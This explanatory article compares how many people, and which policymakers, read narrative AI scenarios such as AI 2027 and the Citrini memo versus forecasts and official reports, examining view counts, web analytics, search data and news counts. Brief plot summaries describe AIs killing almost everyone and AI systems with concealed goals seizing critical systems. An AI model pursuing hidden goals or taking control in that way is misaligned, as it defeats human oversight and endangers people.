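# How many people do AI scenarios and AI forecasts reach, and which do policymakers read?

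## What is being compared, and what counts as reach

Most writing about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) is either a narrative scenario or a quantitative forecast. A scenario sets out a possible future as a sequence of events, usually with dates and actors. A forecast gives a probability, a date range or an extrapolated trend. Related publications include yearly compilations of data, expert surveys that put the same questions to many specialists and report the spread of answers, and government foresight reports, which are studies of possible futures that public bodies write or commission to inform policy. Several scenarios have become news events since 2025. It is harder to establish whether they have more readers than the surveys and official reports, or whether policymakers read them more, because nobody counts readers directly.

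"Dramatic" and "sober" are convenient labels for the form of the two families, not their accuracy. One sober forecast, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, did badly. The median expert on the institute's panel expected the best AI system to score 14% on a hard set of programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one version of the set.

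### The narratives

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company that automates its own research and, by the end of 2027, reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the AIs kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down, changes its methods and ends up with AIs that share human goals.

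Two of the works date from February 2026. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI startup, posted an essay called "Something Big Is Happening". In a shorter version for Fortune magazine, *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) told readers outside the industry that AI had taken over the technical part of his job and would soon threaten theirs. He advised them to pay for a good chatbot and build up savings. Later that month Citrini Research, a little-known investment research firm, and the investor Alap Shah published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written as a memo from June 2028. In the plot, as Fortune (2026) summarised it, AI displaces large numbers of white-collar workers, unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index falls 38%.

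*Europe 2031*, written by a group of researchers, think-tankers and investors, followed in June 2026. Europe 2031's *About* (2026) calls it a "novella-like story". It follows two fictional characters from January 2025 to March 2031, by which time Europe has lost nearly all its power to choose its own path. In July 2026 the AI 2027 team published a more hopeful story, *AI 2040: Plan A* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), in which the American and Chinese governments act in time to delay superintelligence until 2040. It would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

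### The sober works

Epoch AI is a research group that publishes data and trend reports on subjects such as computing power and AI developers' revenues. Other forecasters and some governments use its data in their own work.

For the best-known expert survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities for each milestone. The team fitted a curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. This gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the team asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date moved to 2116. They could not fully explain the gap. A journalist who wants to report one date therefore has to choose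 between two that are almost seventy years apart.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) synthesises research on what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage those risks. World leaders asked for the series at a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report makes no specific policy recommendations. The *AI Index* (2026), published yearly by Stanford University's institute HAI, collects data on AI's technical progress, economic influence and effects on society. The institute lists policymakers first among the index's intended readers.

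The last two sets of scenarios compared here are official. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures, from a slowdown in AI progress to a runaway acceleration. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

Much of this second family covers the past or present rather than the future. The AI Index mainly measures what has already happened, and most of the Safety Report concerns present evidence, with one section on capabilities by 2030. Both belong in the comparison because an official who wants to know where AI is heading could read either one instead of a scenario.

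### Works that belong partly to both families

*AI 2027* is the hardest to classify. Five technical supplements, collected in AI 2027's *Research* section, support the story. They forecast computing power, the date when AI outperforms human programmers, the speed of progress after that, the goals AIs end up with, and security at AI companies. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the team finished most of the computing forecast early and used it directly in the story. The forecasts of dates and speed came later. By then, moving the timeline to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting, so these supplements mainly explain the reasoning behind a timeline the team had already written.

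The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. Soon after the launch he complained, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, that a lot of people seemed to have missed the supplements, which he thinks separate the work from a "cool story". This is an author's impression, not a count, but it suggests classifying the work as a narrative, since that is what most of its audience encountered. The number of visitors to the site would be a poor measure of how many people looked at the underlying forecasts.

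Shumer's essay has the opposite problem, because it has no dated sequence of future events, only a horizon of one to five years that Shumer attributes to the people building the systems. He said he was not making predictions, but reporting what had already happened to him. The essay is included with the narratives because it tells a personal story and spread in the same month as Citrini's memo. Strictly, though, it is an opinion essay, so if a gap between the families disappeared when it was excluded, that gap would not be evidence about scenarios.

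The Government Office for Science defines scenarios as "structured, evidence informed narratives". Its staff chose six uncertainties, including AI capability, security and job displacement, and gave each a scale from 1 to 5. They then combined the settings into five coherent futures and wrote an account of each. In the fifth, "Take-Off", the United States and China neglect safety as they race each other, and AI systems with concealed goals gain control of critical systems. *AI 2027* has a similar plot, but the Government Office for Science presents five futures side by side, without characters or any estimate of how likely each future is.

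The think tank Centre for Future Generations used a similar method for *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which offers policymakers five scenarios. The team started with the 512 possible combinations of answers to nine yes-or-no questions about the future, discarded the implausible or irrelevant ones, and grouped the rest. They drew evidence from Epoch AI, the AI Index and the Safety Report, and sought informal feedback from other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*. Daan Juijn later co-wrote *Europe 2031*.

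Asking which works are predictions does not help sort them. Citrini's preface, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls the memo "a scenario, not a prediction". *Europe 2031* and the British government also disclaim prediction. *AI 2040* is mainly a recommendation, although the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* site says that the effects it describes after governments adopt the plan are real predictions. Of the works that tell a story, only *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, gives predictive accuracy as its goal. The disclaimers may make little difference to readers. Pearl (2026), in *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*, recalls that some readers of his own book of hypothetical scenarios came to him for advice even though he had told them not to base decisions on it.

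Some of the same people are also involved on both sides. Philip Fox is a core writer of the Safety Report and an author of *Europe 2031*. Lifland informally reviewed the Safety Report, and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs it, recommends *AI 2027* on the front page of that scenario. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* is a joint post by Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project. A minister can therefore learn about a trend that Epoch AI measured by reading a scenario, which would not be included in a count of Epoch AI's own readers.

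The practical rule is to sort each work by the form in which most of its audience encounters it. A single chronological story counts as a narrative, whatever its appendix contains. Surveys, data reports and sets of parallel official scenarios count as sober works.

### From being shown a work to acting on it

Reach here means the number of people exposed to a work, whether or not they read it. Exposure is the first of several steps, and each audience measure counts people at a different step.

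| Step | What records it | What the record misses |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is shown the work | Views: a platform's count of the times it displayed a post or played a video, under its own rule | Whether the person paid attention; repeat displays to one person |
| Opens it | Visitors or active users: browsers or devices that a website's analytics counts once within a set period; downloads | Whether the person read beyond the first screen; copies passed on by email |
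| Reads it | Surveys and interviews; time spent on a page | Faulty memory, and the wish to seem well read |
| Remembers it | Recall tests; searches for the title, more loosely | Readers who never search; searchers who never read |
| Cites it | News mentions; academic citations; policy citations, meaning references in documents by governments, legislatures, international bodies or think tanks | Reading without citing, and citing without reading |
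| Acts on it | Use: a visible effect on what an official says, commissions or decides | Influence that nobody admits to in public |

Writers often report a figure from one row as if it belonged to another. Linas, in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, wrote that 16 million people "read" Citrini's memo on the social network X. Another newsletter, Baseline Crypto's *Is the global intelligence crisis a crypto opportunity*, gave a figure of over 22 million "views". Neither is a strong source, but the second uses the right unit. X counts each time a post is displayed, so one person who scrolls past it three times can add three views.

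The longer a scenario is, the wider the gap between opening it and reading it. *Europe 2031* is 18,000 words long, according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. Reading it all takes 72 minutes at 250 words a minute, but a basic visitor count doesn't distinguish someone who did so from someone who left after the first paragraph. Lifland told AXRP that a scenario is more compelling to read to the end than an abstract argument, which may be true, but visitor counts can't confirm it.

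Readers don't always remember a forecast as it was written. Many people fixed on the year in the title of *AI 2027*, more than the team had expected. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the front page explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not to arrive, were somewhat later. Lifland recalled that journalists also attributed his forecasts to Kokotajlo, although the label beside the graphs gave the right name. A news mention therefore shows that a journalist knew of the work, but it is poor evidence that the journalist or readers understood the forecast.

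People don't always go through these steps in order. An official may act on a colleague's briefing without opening the original. The Government Office for Science plans for this by spreading its scenarios through briefings, workshops and guidance. It reports that departments have widely used its earlier set, developed in 2023 and published in April 2025, to test policies against different futures. This is the producer's own claim and lacks detail, but if it is right, officials can make considerable use of a work that has a very small public audience. A work can also have a large public audience without much use by officials. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that Citrini's memo may have contributed to a fall in share prices, but that would be an effect on investors, not evidence that officials acted on it.

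### Why a single total cannot rank the works

Views, visitors and downloads can't be added together to rank works by reach, because none of them is a count of people. Suppose one person scrolls past a post about a scenario three times, opens the website on a phone and again on a laptop, and then plays the video version. The counters will record four views and two visitors. Suppose also that an official downloads a foresight report once and forwards it to eleven colleagues, who all read it. The counter will record one download for twelve readers. A total would put the scenario far ahead of the report, even though the report reached more people.

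Most of the works also exist in several versions, with separate counters or none. *Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026) is available as a web page, a PDF, an e-book, an audio narration and a podcast feed. Shumer's essay has a long version on his own site and a short one at Fortune. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), a survey of AI researchers, circulated as a preprint before it appeared in a journal, so anyone tallying its citations has to merge two records without counting the same paper twice.

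Differences in age also distort the totals. By December 2026, *AI 2027* had been out for twenty months and *AI 2040* for five. The AI Index has appeared since 2017, and the hundreds of academic citations Stanford HAI reports are for previous editions combined. A viral post gets most of its views within days, whereas citations build up over years, so a comparison in the first month favours the stories and one after several years favours the survey. Comparing works close in date, length or authorship reduces the distortion.

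The intended audiences also differ. Citrini wrote for investors and Shumer for the friends and relatives of people in technology. The British scenarios are for civil servants, a much smaller group, so the report could reach all its intended readers and still have a negligible readership compared with a popular post on X.

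## Visits, views and downloads

Shumer's essay has the largest audience figure of any of these works. Users of X had viewed it 85 million times by 28 February 2026, according to *The week the AI scare turned real* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Epoch AI's website had 987,000 active users in 2025. The 86 to 1 ratio between these figures means little, because X counts displays of a post and Epoch AI counts browsers or devices. Measured by the number of people who opened each work, Shumer's lead is much smaller, probably between two and nine to one.

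### The published figures

Shumer's essay got about 86% of its February views in roughly two days. He posted it on Tuesday 10 February, and by Thursday morning it had 73 million views. It took more than two weeks to get the other 12 million. The 73 million figure comes from a New York magazine interview, reposted as QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You* (2026), in which the interviewer attributes it to X's "not-always-reliable metrics".

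The figures for Citrini's memo vary more. The Asia Business Daily's *S&P 500 Index May Drop 38% in Two Years* reports 7.5 million views on X, compared with 16 million in Linas and over 22 million in Baseline Crypto. Rennison (2026), in *Bleak research report stokes AI debate on Wall Street*, wrote only that people had viewed it millions of times. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) has the best figure, 19 million views in a day, because it gives a period and makes clear that the views were of the social media post that launched the 7,000-word memo, not of the memo itself.

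These numbers may be consistent, since views accumulate and journalists may have checked on different days. The Asia Business Daily's count is probably the earliest, though the article dates the fall in share prices to 22 February, which can't be right because that was a Sunday.

*AI 2027* has its own website. A few weeks after the launch in April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that almost a million people had visited it and that 166,000 had watched two of the authors on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. They did not explain how they counted. The visitor figure also leaves out people who only heard about the scenario elsewhere. There were probably many, since Kokotajlo went on Glenn Beck's show and the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, and one YouTuber recapped the whole scenario page by page in a video that drew 575 comments.

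Epoch AI (2026) reports that it had 987,000 active users in 2025, 4.3 times as many as in 2024, which implies about 230,000 that year. The most visited page was the front page of its benchmarking hub, which compares the test scores of current AI models. Many users therefore came to check how good AI is now and may never have seen a forecast.

Epoch AI's newsletter had 10,300 subscribers at the start of 2026. It sent 40 issues in 2025, for a total of fewer than 412,000 emails (40 × 10,300), since the list nearly tripled over the year. Epoch AI also counts 107 "notable mentions" in media and reports, but doesn't explain what makes a mention notable. One example it lists is a technical supplement to *AI 2027*.

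| Work or publisher | Figure | Unit | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shumer's essay | 85 million | Views on X | 10 to 28 February 2026 | Lichtenberg |
| Citrini's memo | 19 million | Views of the launch post | One day, February 2026 | Axios |
| *AI 2027* | Almost 1 million | Visitors to the website | A few weeks, from April 2025 | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| *AI 2027* authors on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast | 166,000 | People who "watched" | The same weeks | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
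| Epoch AI, all work | 987,000 | Active website users | 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Epoch AI, newsletter | 10,300 | Subscribers | January 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Epoch AI, all work | 107 | "Notable mentions" | 2025 | Epoch AI |

### How the counters work

According to X's *About view counts*, a post gains a view when anyone logged in sees it in the main feed, in a search or on a profile, even if that person wrote it. A guide by Cheyenne V. for customers of Meltwater, a media-monitoring company, adds that seeing any part of the post is enough. A view of a long essay may therefore mean that someone saw only a headline and a picture.

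View counts also miss some readers. They exclude people who read a post without logging in and people who see it embedded in a news article, which matters for a post that made the news. Shumer told his interviewer that friends outside the technology industry had seen the essay passed around their offices, and other people read the version in Fortune. Repeat displays probably inflate the count by more than these omissions reduce it, because a viral post can reappear in the same person's feed each time another account shares it.

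Outsiders have no good way to check X's view counts. X does not explain on its help page whether it removes views by automated accounts. If an author pays to promote a post, X shows only the author how many of the views were paid for, and only for posts from the past 30 days. For videos, X records how many different users played through each part. A similar record for text would show how far people got through Shumer's essay.

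YouTube used to count a view only when a person started the video and kept it playing past a minimum time, according to PPC Land, a trade publication about online advertising. YouTube never published the minimum, although many people believed it was thirty seconds. In August 2026 YouTube began counting a view from the first frame in every format. It had done this for Shorts, its short videos, since March 2025, and it also counts each replay of a Short.

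YouTube still measures the older idea of a view separately, as an "engaged view". If a video starts playing in someone's feed, YouTube counts a view immediately and an engaged view once the video has played for some seconds. A click on the thumbnail counts as both. Autoplay can therefore add views from people who were only scrolling past.

YouTube also removes some duplicates that X would keep. According to *How engagement metrics are counted*, YouTube may freeze or revise a total while it checks for illegitimate activity, and it discards "low-quality playbacks", such as one person playing a video on several devices. The Dwarkesh Patel interview's 166,000 views date from when YouTube counted more strictly, so they are a better sign of attention than the same number of views on X or on a video released on YouTube this autumn.

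Website analytics tools are meant to count visitors rather than displays. They usually recognise a returning browser by a cookie, a small file stored in the browser, so a person who deletes cookies between visits counts as two visitors. Someone who blocks the software may not be counted at all. The common tools filter out known bots but can miss those that imitate an ordinary browser. Epoch AI does not define "active user". In Google Analytics, the most widely used tool, a first visit is enough to count as one, so an active user may not have read anything.

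Similarweb, which sells traffic data, usually has no access to a site's own records, so it estimates visits by extrapolating from a sample of internet users and other data. Site owners can connect their Google Analytics accounts to validate the results. The October 2025 numbers in Similarweb's *Top 10 ai-2027.com Competitors* (2025) are estimates of this kind.

Epoch AI's own figures provide a rough check on Similarweb's estimates. Similarweb estimated 409,800 visits to epoch.ai in October. Twelve such months would make 4.9 million visits, or about five for each of the 987,000 users in Epoch AI's figures. That is possible for a site with databases that people come back to, but October may also have been busier than the average month, because the audience was growing fast. The check shows that the two sources are compatible, but not much more.

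### From views to readers

Estimating how many people read an essay from its views requires knowing what share of views lead someone to open it and what share of those people finish it. Neither share is public for Shumer's essay, so the calculation below uses a pessimistic and an optimistic assumption for each.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Views on X | 85 million | 85 million |
| Share who open the essay | 2% | 10% |
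| People who open it | 1.7 million | 8.5 million |
| Share of those who finish | 10% | 20% |
| People who finish it | 170,000 | 1.7 million |

The two results differ by a factor of ten, and both assumptions in each column are guesses. The table is also based on one view per person. If each person saw the post twice on average, and the percentages apply to people rather than views, all the results halve, and the low case falls to 85,000 readers.

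Even the high case is only 2% of the headline figure, but that is still a very large readership for an essay about AI. The low case is 16 times the number of subscribers to Epoch AI's mailing list. Some subscribers don't open the newsletters, so the ratio of actual readers may be higher.

The fairest comparison with Epoch AI's website is at the second step, opening the essay, because a website user has also opened a page. On these assumptions, between 1.7 and 8.5 million people opened Shumer's essay, while 987,000 used Epoch AI's site over a full year in which it released more than a hundred publications. The essay's figure is 1.7 to 8.6 times as large. Epoch AI comes out slightly ahead only if the low case is right and each person saw the post twice.

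Applying the same percentages to the 19 million views of Citrini's launch post gives 38,000 to 380,000 people who finished the memo. The true figure is more likely to be near the low end, since the memo takes 28 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

Not everyone who commented publicly on the memo had read it closely. Rennison reported that Christopher Waller, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, rejected its view of unemployment two days after it came out but said he had not read it "deeply".

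### How much of *AI 2027* a visit allows

Similarweb estimates that the average visit to ai-2027.com in October 2025 lasted 2 minutes and 45 seconds. At 250 words a minute, a visitor would read about 690 words in that time. That is less than a tenth of *AI 2027*, which is more than 7,000 words long, and about 4% of a text as long as *Europe 2031*, which has 18,000 words.

An average can hide a small group of people who read for a long time among many who leave at once. Similarweb put the bounce rate, the share of visits that end after a single page, at 49%. If all of those visits lasted no time, the rest would average nearly five and a half minutes, enough to read about 1,360 words. That average is probably too high, because the main story is one long page and somebody could read it for an hour and still count as a bounce.

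The average does, however, limit how many visits could have been complete readings. Reading 7,000 words at normal speed takes 28 minutes. If more than a tenth of visits had lasted that long, the average would have been above 2 minutes and 45 seconds even if everyone else had left instantly. So at most one visit in ten was long enough to read 7,000 words. For 18,000 words, which take 72 minutes, the limit is about one visit in 26.

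People can get around this limit by reading in several sittings, skimming or saving a copy for later. Visitors in October may also have been less committed than those in the first weeks, when friends and favourite bloggers were recommending the scenario. But if the first million visitors came once each and behaved like the October visitors, at most about 100,000 of them read 7,000 words or more.

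That is the same order of magnitude as the low estimate for Shumer's essay, although the headline figures for the two works are a million visitors and 85 million views. Most of that 85-fold difference could come from comparing visitors with views.

Visits to Epoch AI's site were shorter still, at 1 minute and 18 seconds, which is enough time to read about 325 words. Many of its publications consist of a graph and a short explanation, which a visitor can read in full in a minute, whereas someone who leaves *AI 2027* after the same time has read only the opening. The shorter visits therefore don't show that Epoch AI's audience was less interested.

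### A month or a year

The choice of period affects the comparison between *AI 2027* and Epoch AI more than any of the counting rules do. *AI 2027* had almost a million visitors in a "few weeks", while Epoch AI had 987,000 users in all of 2025, or about 82,000 a month. If the "few weeks" amounted to about a month, the scenario's monthly figure is about 12 times Epoch AI's.

Dividing Epoch AI's yearly figure by twelve gives only a minimum for its average monthly audience, though, because a researcher who opens the site every month counts once in the yearly total but would count in all twelve monthly totals. The true average was at least 82,000 and probably higher. If it was 150,000, the scenario's lead in its best month shrinks to less than 7 to 1.

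The two published totals are almost equal, at nearly a million for *AI 2027* and 987,000 for Epoch AI. They don't show that sober work reaches as many people as dramatic work, because Epoch AI's total covers the year, while the scenario's ends after a few weeks and people kept visiting. If the scenario gained only 100,000 new visitors a month from May to December, it finished 2025 with about 1.8 million, nearly twice Epoch AI's total.

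The *AI 2027* website, ai-2027.com, probably had between 410,000 and 990,000 visits in October, half a year after the scenario was published. Similarweb gives no visit total for the site, so this estimate is based on its rank, which was 65,045th in the world. Similarweb compares the site with ten others, and among those ten a better rank always goes with more visits. The nearest site ranked above *AI 2027*, that of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had 987,900 visits. The nearest below, Epoch AI's, ranked 123,050th and had 409,800.

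Together with the length of visits, this gives a rough measure of total attention. Visitors spent about 8,900 hours on Epoch AI's site in October 2025 and between 19,000 and 45,000 hours on *AI 2027*, two to five times as much. These numbers rest on Similarweb's estimates, and the range for *AI 2027* also depends on the inference from its rank. They suggest that *AI 2027* kept its lead after its launch, but by less than the 12 to 1 of the first month.

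These ratios also depend on what counts as one work. *AI 2027* is a single story with supplements, whereas Epoch AI's total covers everything on its site, including databases and publications from earlier years. No single Epoch AI forecast is likely to have had close to 987,000 readers. Comparing one scenario with one trend report would favour the scenario far more than comparing the two sites does. Similarweb estimates that the AI Futures Project's organisational website, which has no story on its front page, had only 73,500 visits in October.

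Epoch AI also reaches policymakers directly. In 2025 its staff briefed members of the US Congress at a conference, spoke to congressional staff, and advised the UK AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office. A dozen officials reached this way would add at most a dozen users to Epoch's yearly web traffic, but they may matter more than a hundred thousand anonymous visitors for the question of what policymakers read.

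### Official reports

Even rough calculations like these are impossible for the official studies, because there seem to be no public figures for visits to or downloads of the *International AI Safety Report*, the OECD's scenarios or the British government's *AI Scenarios 2030*. The publishers say how many experts and countries took part, which is evidence of the effort and standing behind a report but not of its audience.

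The bodies concerned almost certainly have some of the missing numbers, since most public websites run analytics. In Britain, anyone could request them from the Government Office for Science under freedom of information law. A useful release would separate visits to the summary from visits to the full report and show how much traffic came from government networks. Download counts alone would be a poor substitute because they miss people who read the web version.

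The best evidence on how many people open official reports comes from institutions that have studied their own. In *Which World Bank Reports Are Widely Read?*, World Bank staff members Doemeland and Trevino (2014) examined downloads and citations of the bank's policy reports. Nearly half of the reports were explicitly intended to inform public debate or influence people who work on development. More than 31% of the reports had never been downloaded, and only about 13% had been downloaded at least 250 times. Almost 87% had never been cited.

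The United Nations found something similar in 2025 when it reviewed how its staff carry out the tasks that member states give them. Reuters reported that August that Secretary-General António Guterres had told member states that the UN secretariat produced 1,100 reports the previous year and that many were not widely read. The top 5% were each downloaded more than 5,500 times, while one in five had fewer than 1,000 downloads. Guterres added that a download doesn't necessarily mean anybody read the report.

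Given these findings, we can't assume that people read a report just because an important institution published it. Readership is also very uneven. The top 5% of the UN's output is about 55 reports, and their typical readership is a poor guide to that of the other thousand or so.

These percentages are a poor guide to AI foresight. Many World Bank reports deal with one sector in one country, and staff may hand them directly to that country's government, so a report with no downloads may still have reached its intended readers. Many UN reports exist because a resolution requires one every year or two. There are few AI studies, newspapers follow their subject closely, and some come out alongside a summit. Doemeland and Trevino found that expensive, complex reports covering several sectors tended to get more downloads. The *International AI Safety Report* is more like those than like an average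 World Bank study, and it very likely has at least 250 downloads.

It would be less surprising if its audience were far smaller than that of *AI 2027*. A UN report just inside the top 5% has about 5,500 downloads, while *AI 2027* had roughly 180 times as many visitors in its first weeks. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because someone who downloads a report has shown more interest than someone who clicks on a link. But even if only one visitor in 26 read the scenario through, it would have had about 38,000 readers, seven times the UN report's downloads.

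Even 1,000 downloads could be enough for a UN report if they came from officials in the delegations of the UN's 193 member states, or about five officials in each. But the World Bank's and the UN's figures don't distinguish officials from students or journalists.

Unlike all the figures for AI scenarios, the World Bank study included works that found few readers. The counts for *AI 2027*, Shumer's essay and Citrini's memo are public because they were unusually high. Authors rarely announce low counts, and journalists have no reason to report them. Later scenarios spread less widely, and there are surely others that hardly anyone opened. Comparing the most successful stories with a typical official report therefore exaggerates how much telling a story adds to a work's reach.

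## Search interest and news mentions

Anyone can look up the search interest, Wikipedia page views and news mentions of any work, while view counts are mostly public for works that did well. These three measures could help correct the bias towards successful works, but they are least reliable for works with small audiences. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the scenarios and the sober reports on any of them. Citrini's memo got wide coverage in February 2026, mainly from business reporters. Extinction and loss of control are a small part of AI news. Between 2022 and 2024, about 7% of English-language articles on AI's harms mentioned them.

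### How Google Trends works

Google Trends figures show a term's relative share of searches, not the number of searches. Google takes a sample of searches, divides those for the term by all searches in the same place and period, and scales the results from 0 to 100. The highest point on a graph becomes 100 and every other point is a percentage of it, according to the Google News Initiative's *Google Trends understanding the data*, a lesson for journalists.

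Suppose that on the busiest day one search in 10,000 is for Citrini and one in 5 million is for the International AI Safety Report. On a graph of both terms, Citrini peaks at 100 and the report at 0.2, which rounds to zero. On a graph of the report alone, the same searches peak at 100, so a screenshot of a spike to 100 shows only that one day was busier than the others.

A work can also score zero when it is the only term on the graph, because Google shows data only for popular terms and gives the rest a 0. Google also adds small random fluctuations to protect privacy, and these are most visible when few people search for a term. A foresight report could therefore stay at zero for months and then spike without any rise in interest.

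Larger movements can be hard to explain too. *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a sharp rise in searches for both terms on 5 June 2025. Search interest stayed high until 1 August and returned to its earlier trend the next day. A European Commission consultation on high-risk AI systems, one suggested cause, began a day after the rise and closed on a date that did not match the fall. Public interest usually fades gradually, so the abrupt end looks more like automated searching or a change in measurement. Google says it sometimes leaves suspicious searches in the data so that the people behind them don't learn that it has detected the searches.

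Researchers can also read too much into the scale. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) wrote in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* that interest in AI after the launch of ChatGPT was "several orders of magnitude" higher than in the preceding year, citing a Trends graph. The largest ratio that whole numbers from 1 to 100 can show is 100 to 1, or two orders of magnitude. If the earlier figures were zeros, the graph can't show the ratio at all.

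Google's search interest data leaves out repeated searches by one person over a short period and searches by Google's own AI products. It also leaves out questions about a scenario that people ask chatbots. Many more people use chatbots now than in 2022, so the data may understate interest in a work from this year compared with an older one.

### The trouble with titles

A Google Trends query for the scenario AI 2027 also counts searches about AI in the year 2027. According to Google's *Search tips for Trends*, a query without quotation marks matches any search that contains all its words, in any order and alongside other words, so "best AI stocks for 2027" would match. Quotation marks fix the order of the words but still allow others before or after the phrase, according to Google's *Compare Trends search terms*, so "AI 2027 conference" would still match.

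This problem is probably getting worse, because in December 2026 many people are planning for 2027. A rise in searches for "AI 2027" this winter would be weak evidence that people are returning to the scenario. A researcher can exclude words such as "conference" and "stocks" with a minus sign, but has to guess which ones. A Google "topic", which groups searches for the same concept in any language, is a better option if Google has created one for the scenario.

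The titles of the sober works also make search interest hard to measure. People looking for an index fund of AI companies are also likely to search for "AI Index". "International AI Safety Report" has few false matches but probably misses many real ones, because Google Trends does not correct misspellings, add synonyms, or count searches that lack the full title, such as "AI safety report 2026". "Citrini" is a single rare word that matches nearly all searches for the firm by name and hardly any others, which could explain part of any lead it has in Trends.

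### Wikipedia page views

Wikipedia page views avoid the problem of scale because they are absolute counts, which don't depend on how popular other articles are. The Wikimedia Foundation publishes daily view counts for each article and separates out the traffic it identifies as automated. As with views on X, one person can account for several views.

Dror Poleg averages the page views of three articles into an index of public attention and compares it with the layoff rate in the United States. He warns that page views measure attention, not sentiment or the purpose of a search, and that they can change in response to unrelated news. He found no clear sign that the index predicts layoffs.

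The bigger limitation is that views can't be counted until somebody writes an article. If Shumer's essay has no article, its figure is missing rather than low. Citrini's memo had two articles by the end of February 2026, "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" and "The 2028 Artificial Intelligence Crisis", and an editor had proposed deleting the second. A researcher would need to add the views of both, and would still miss any interest from before either article existed. The article on the International AI Safety Report covers the whole series, so its views don't show whether readers were interested in the 2026 edition or the first.

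### Counting news articles

Researchers usually count news mentions with GDELT, Media Cloud or both. GDELT, the Global Data on Events, Location and Tone Project, monitors online news in many languages. Researchers can search it for a term and get links to the articles that mention it, along with details such as the date and outlet. Media Cloud, a research platform, maintains lists of news outlets, and researchers can count the matching articles within one list. GDELT finds more articles, but some come from corporate blogs and sites that republish press releases.

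Counts of AI news can differ several times over depending on the tool used. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) searched GDELT for 40 AI-related terms in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024 and got 921,057 links. Only 178,172 of these, about 19%, came from outlets on a Media Cloud list of English-language news sources. The team could retrieve the text of only 31,252 of those, because the rest had disappeared or required payment or registration. Any of these three totals could be reported as the amount of AI news, though the largest is 29 times the smallest.

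Duplicate articles are one reason that raw search counts can overstate news coverage of AI. Ryazanov and colleagues searched 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites and retrieved 15,539 articles. They removed 4,827 duplicates and near-duplicates, 4,525 pages that mentioned AI only outside the body of the article, and 132 articles in other languages. That left 6,055 articles, so the first count was more than two and a half times the final one.

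Whether to remove copies depends on the question. Each newspaper that reprints an article brings it to new readers, so a researcher measuring exposure should keep the copies. A researcher who wants to know how many newsrooms chose to write about a work should count all copies as one article. Copies can be hard to identify because newspapers often change the headline. Two days after the launch of *AI 2027*, the Indian daily Financial Express ran an article about it by Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, under the headline *A Leading AI Lab Predicts the Forthcoming Gloom* (Roose, 2025). The headline calls the AI Futures Project an AI lab, although the article describes it as a non-profit. A program that matched identical headlines would count this and the New York Times version as two articles.

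Press releases can also look like news. The Australian news agency AAP carries PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) on its website, with a note that AAP had no part in creating it. Allaham and colleagues used the Media Cloud list partly to exclude sites such as prnewswire.com. That kind of filter excludes whole websites, so a release on a news agency's site could get through and add to the apparent coverage of the Safety Report.

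Paywalls probably lower the count for Citrini's memo more than for the other works, because the Financial Times, the Wall Street Journal, Bloomberg and the Economist all covered it and all charge readers. Bloomberg Government, Bloomberg's service for people who follow US policy, showed non-subscribers only the opening of Bloomberg's article. That opening named Citrini, so a keyword search would have found the article. A search might miss a paywalled article that mentioned the memo only in its eighth paragraph.

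Article counts treat a story in the New York Times the same as one on a small local site, and a full-page feature the same as a passing mention. They are a much better measure of how often journalists wrote about a work than of how many people read about it.

### What English-only counts miss

Language is a more serious gap, because even studies described as global often cover only English. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed news from 27 countries, but used English keywords and a list of outlets that publish in English, so its Asian articles don't represent what most people in Asia read.

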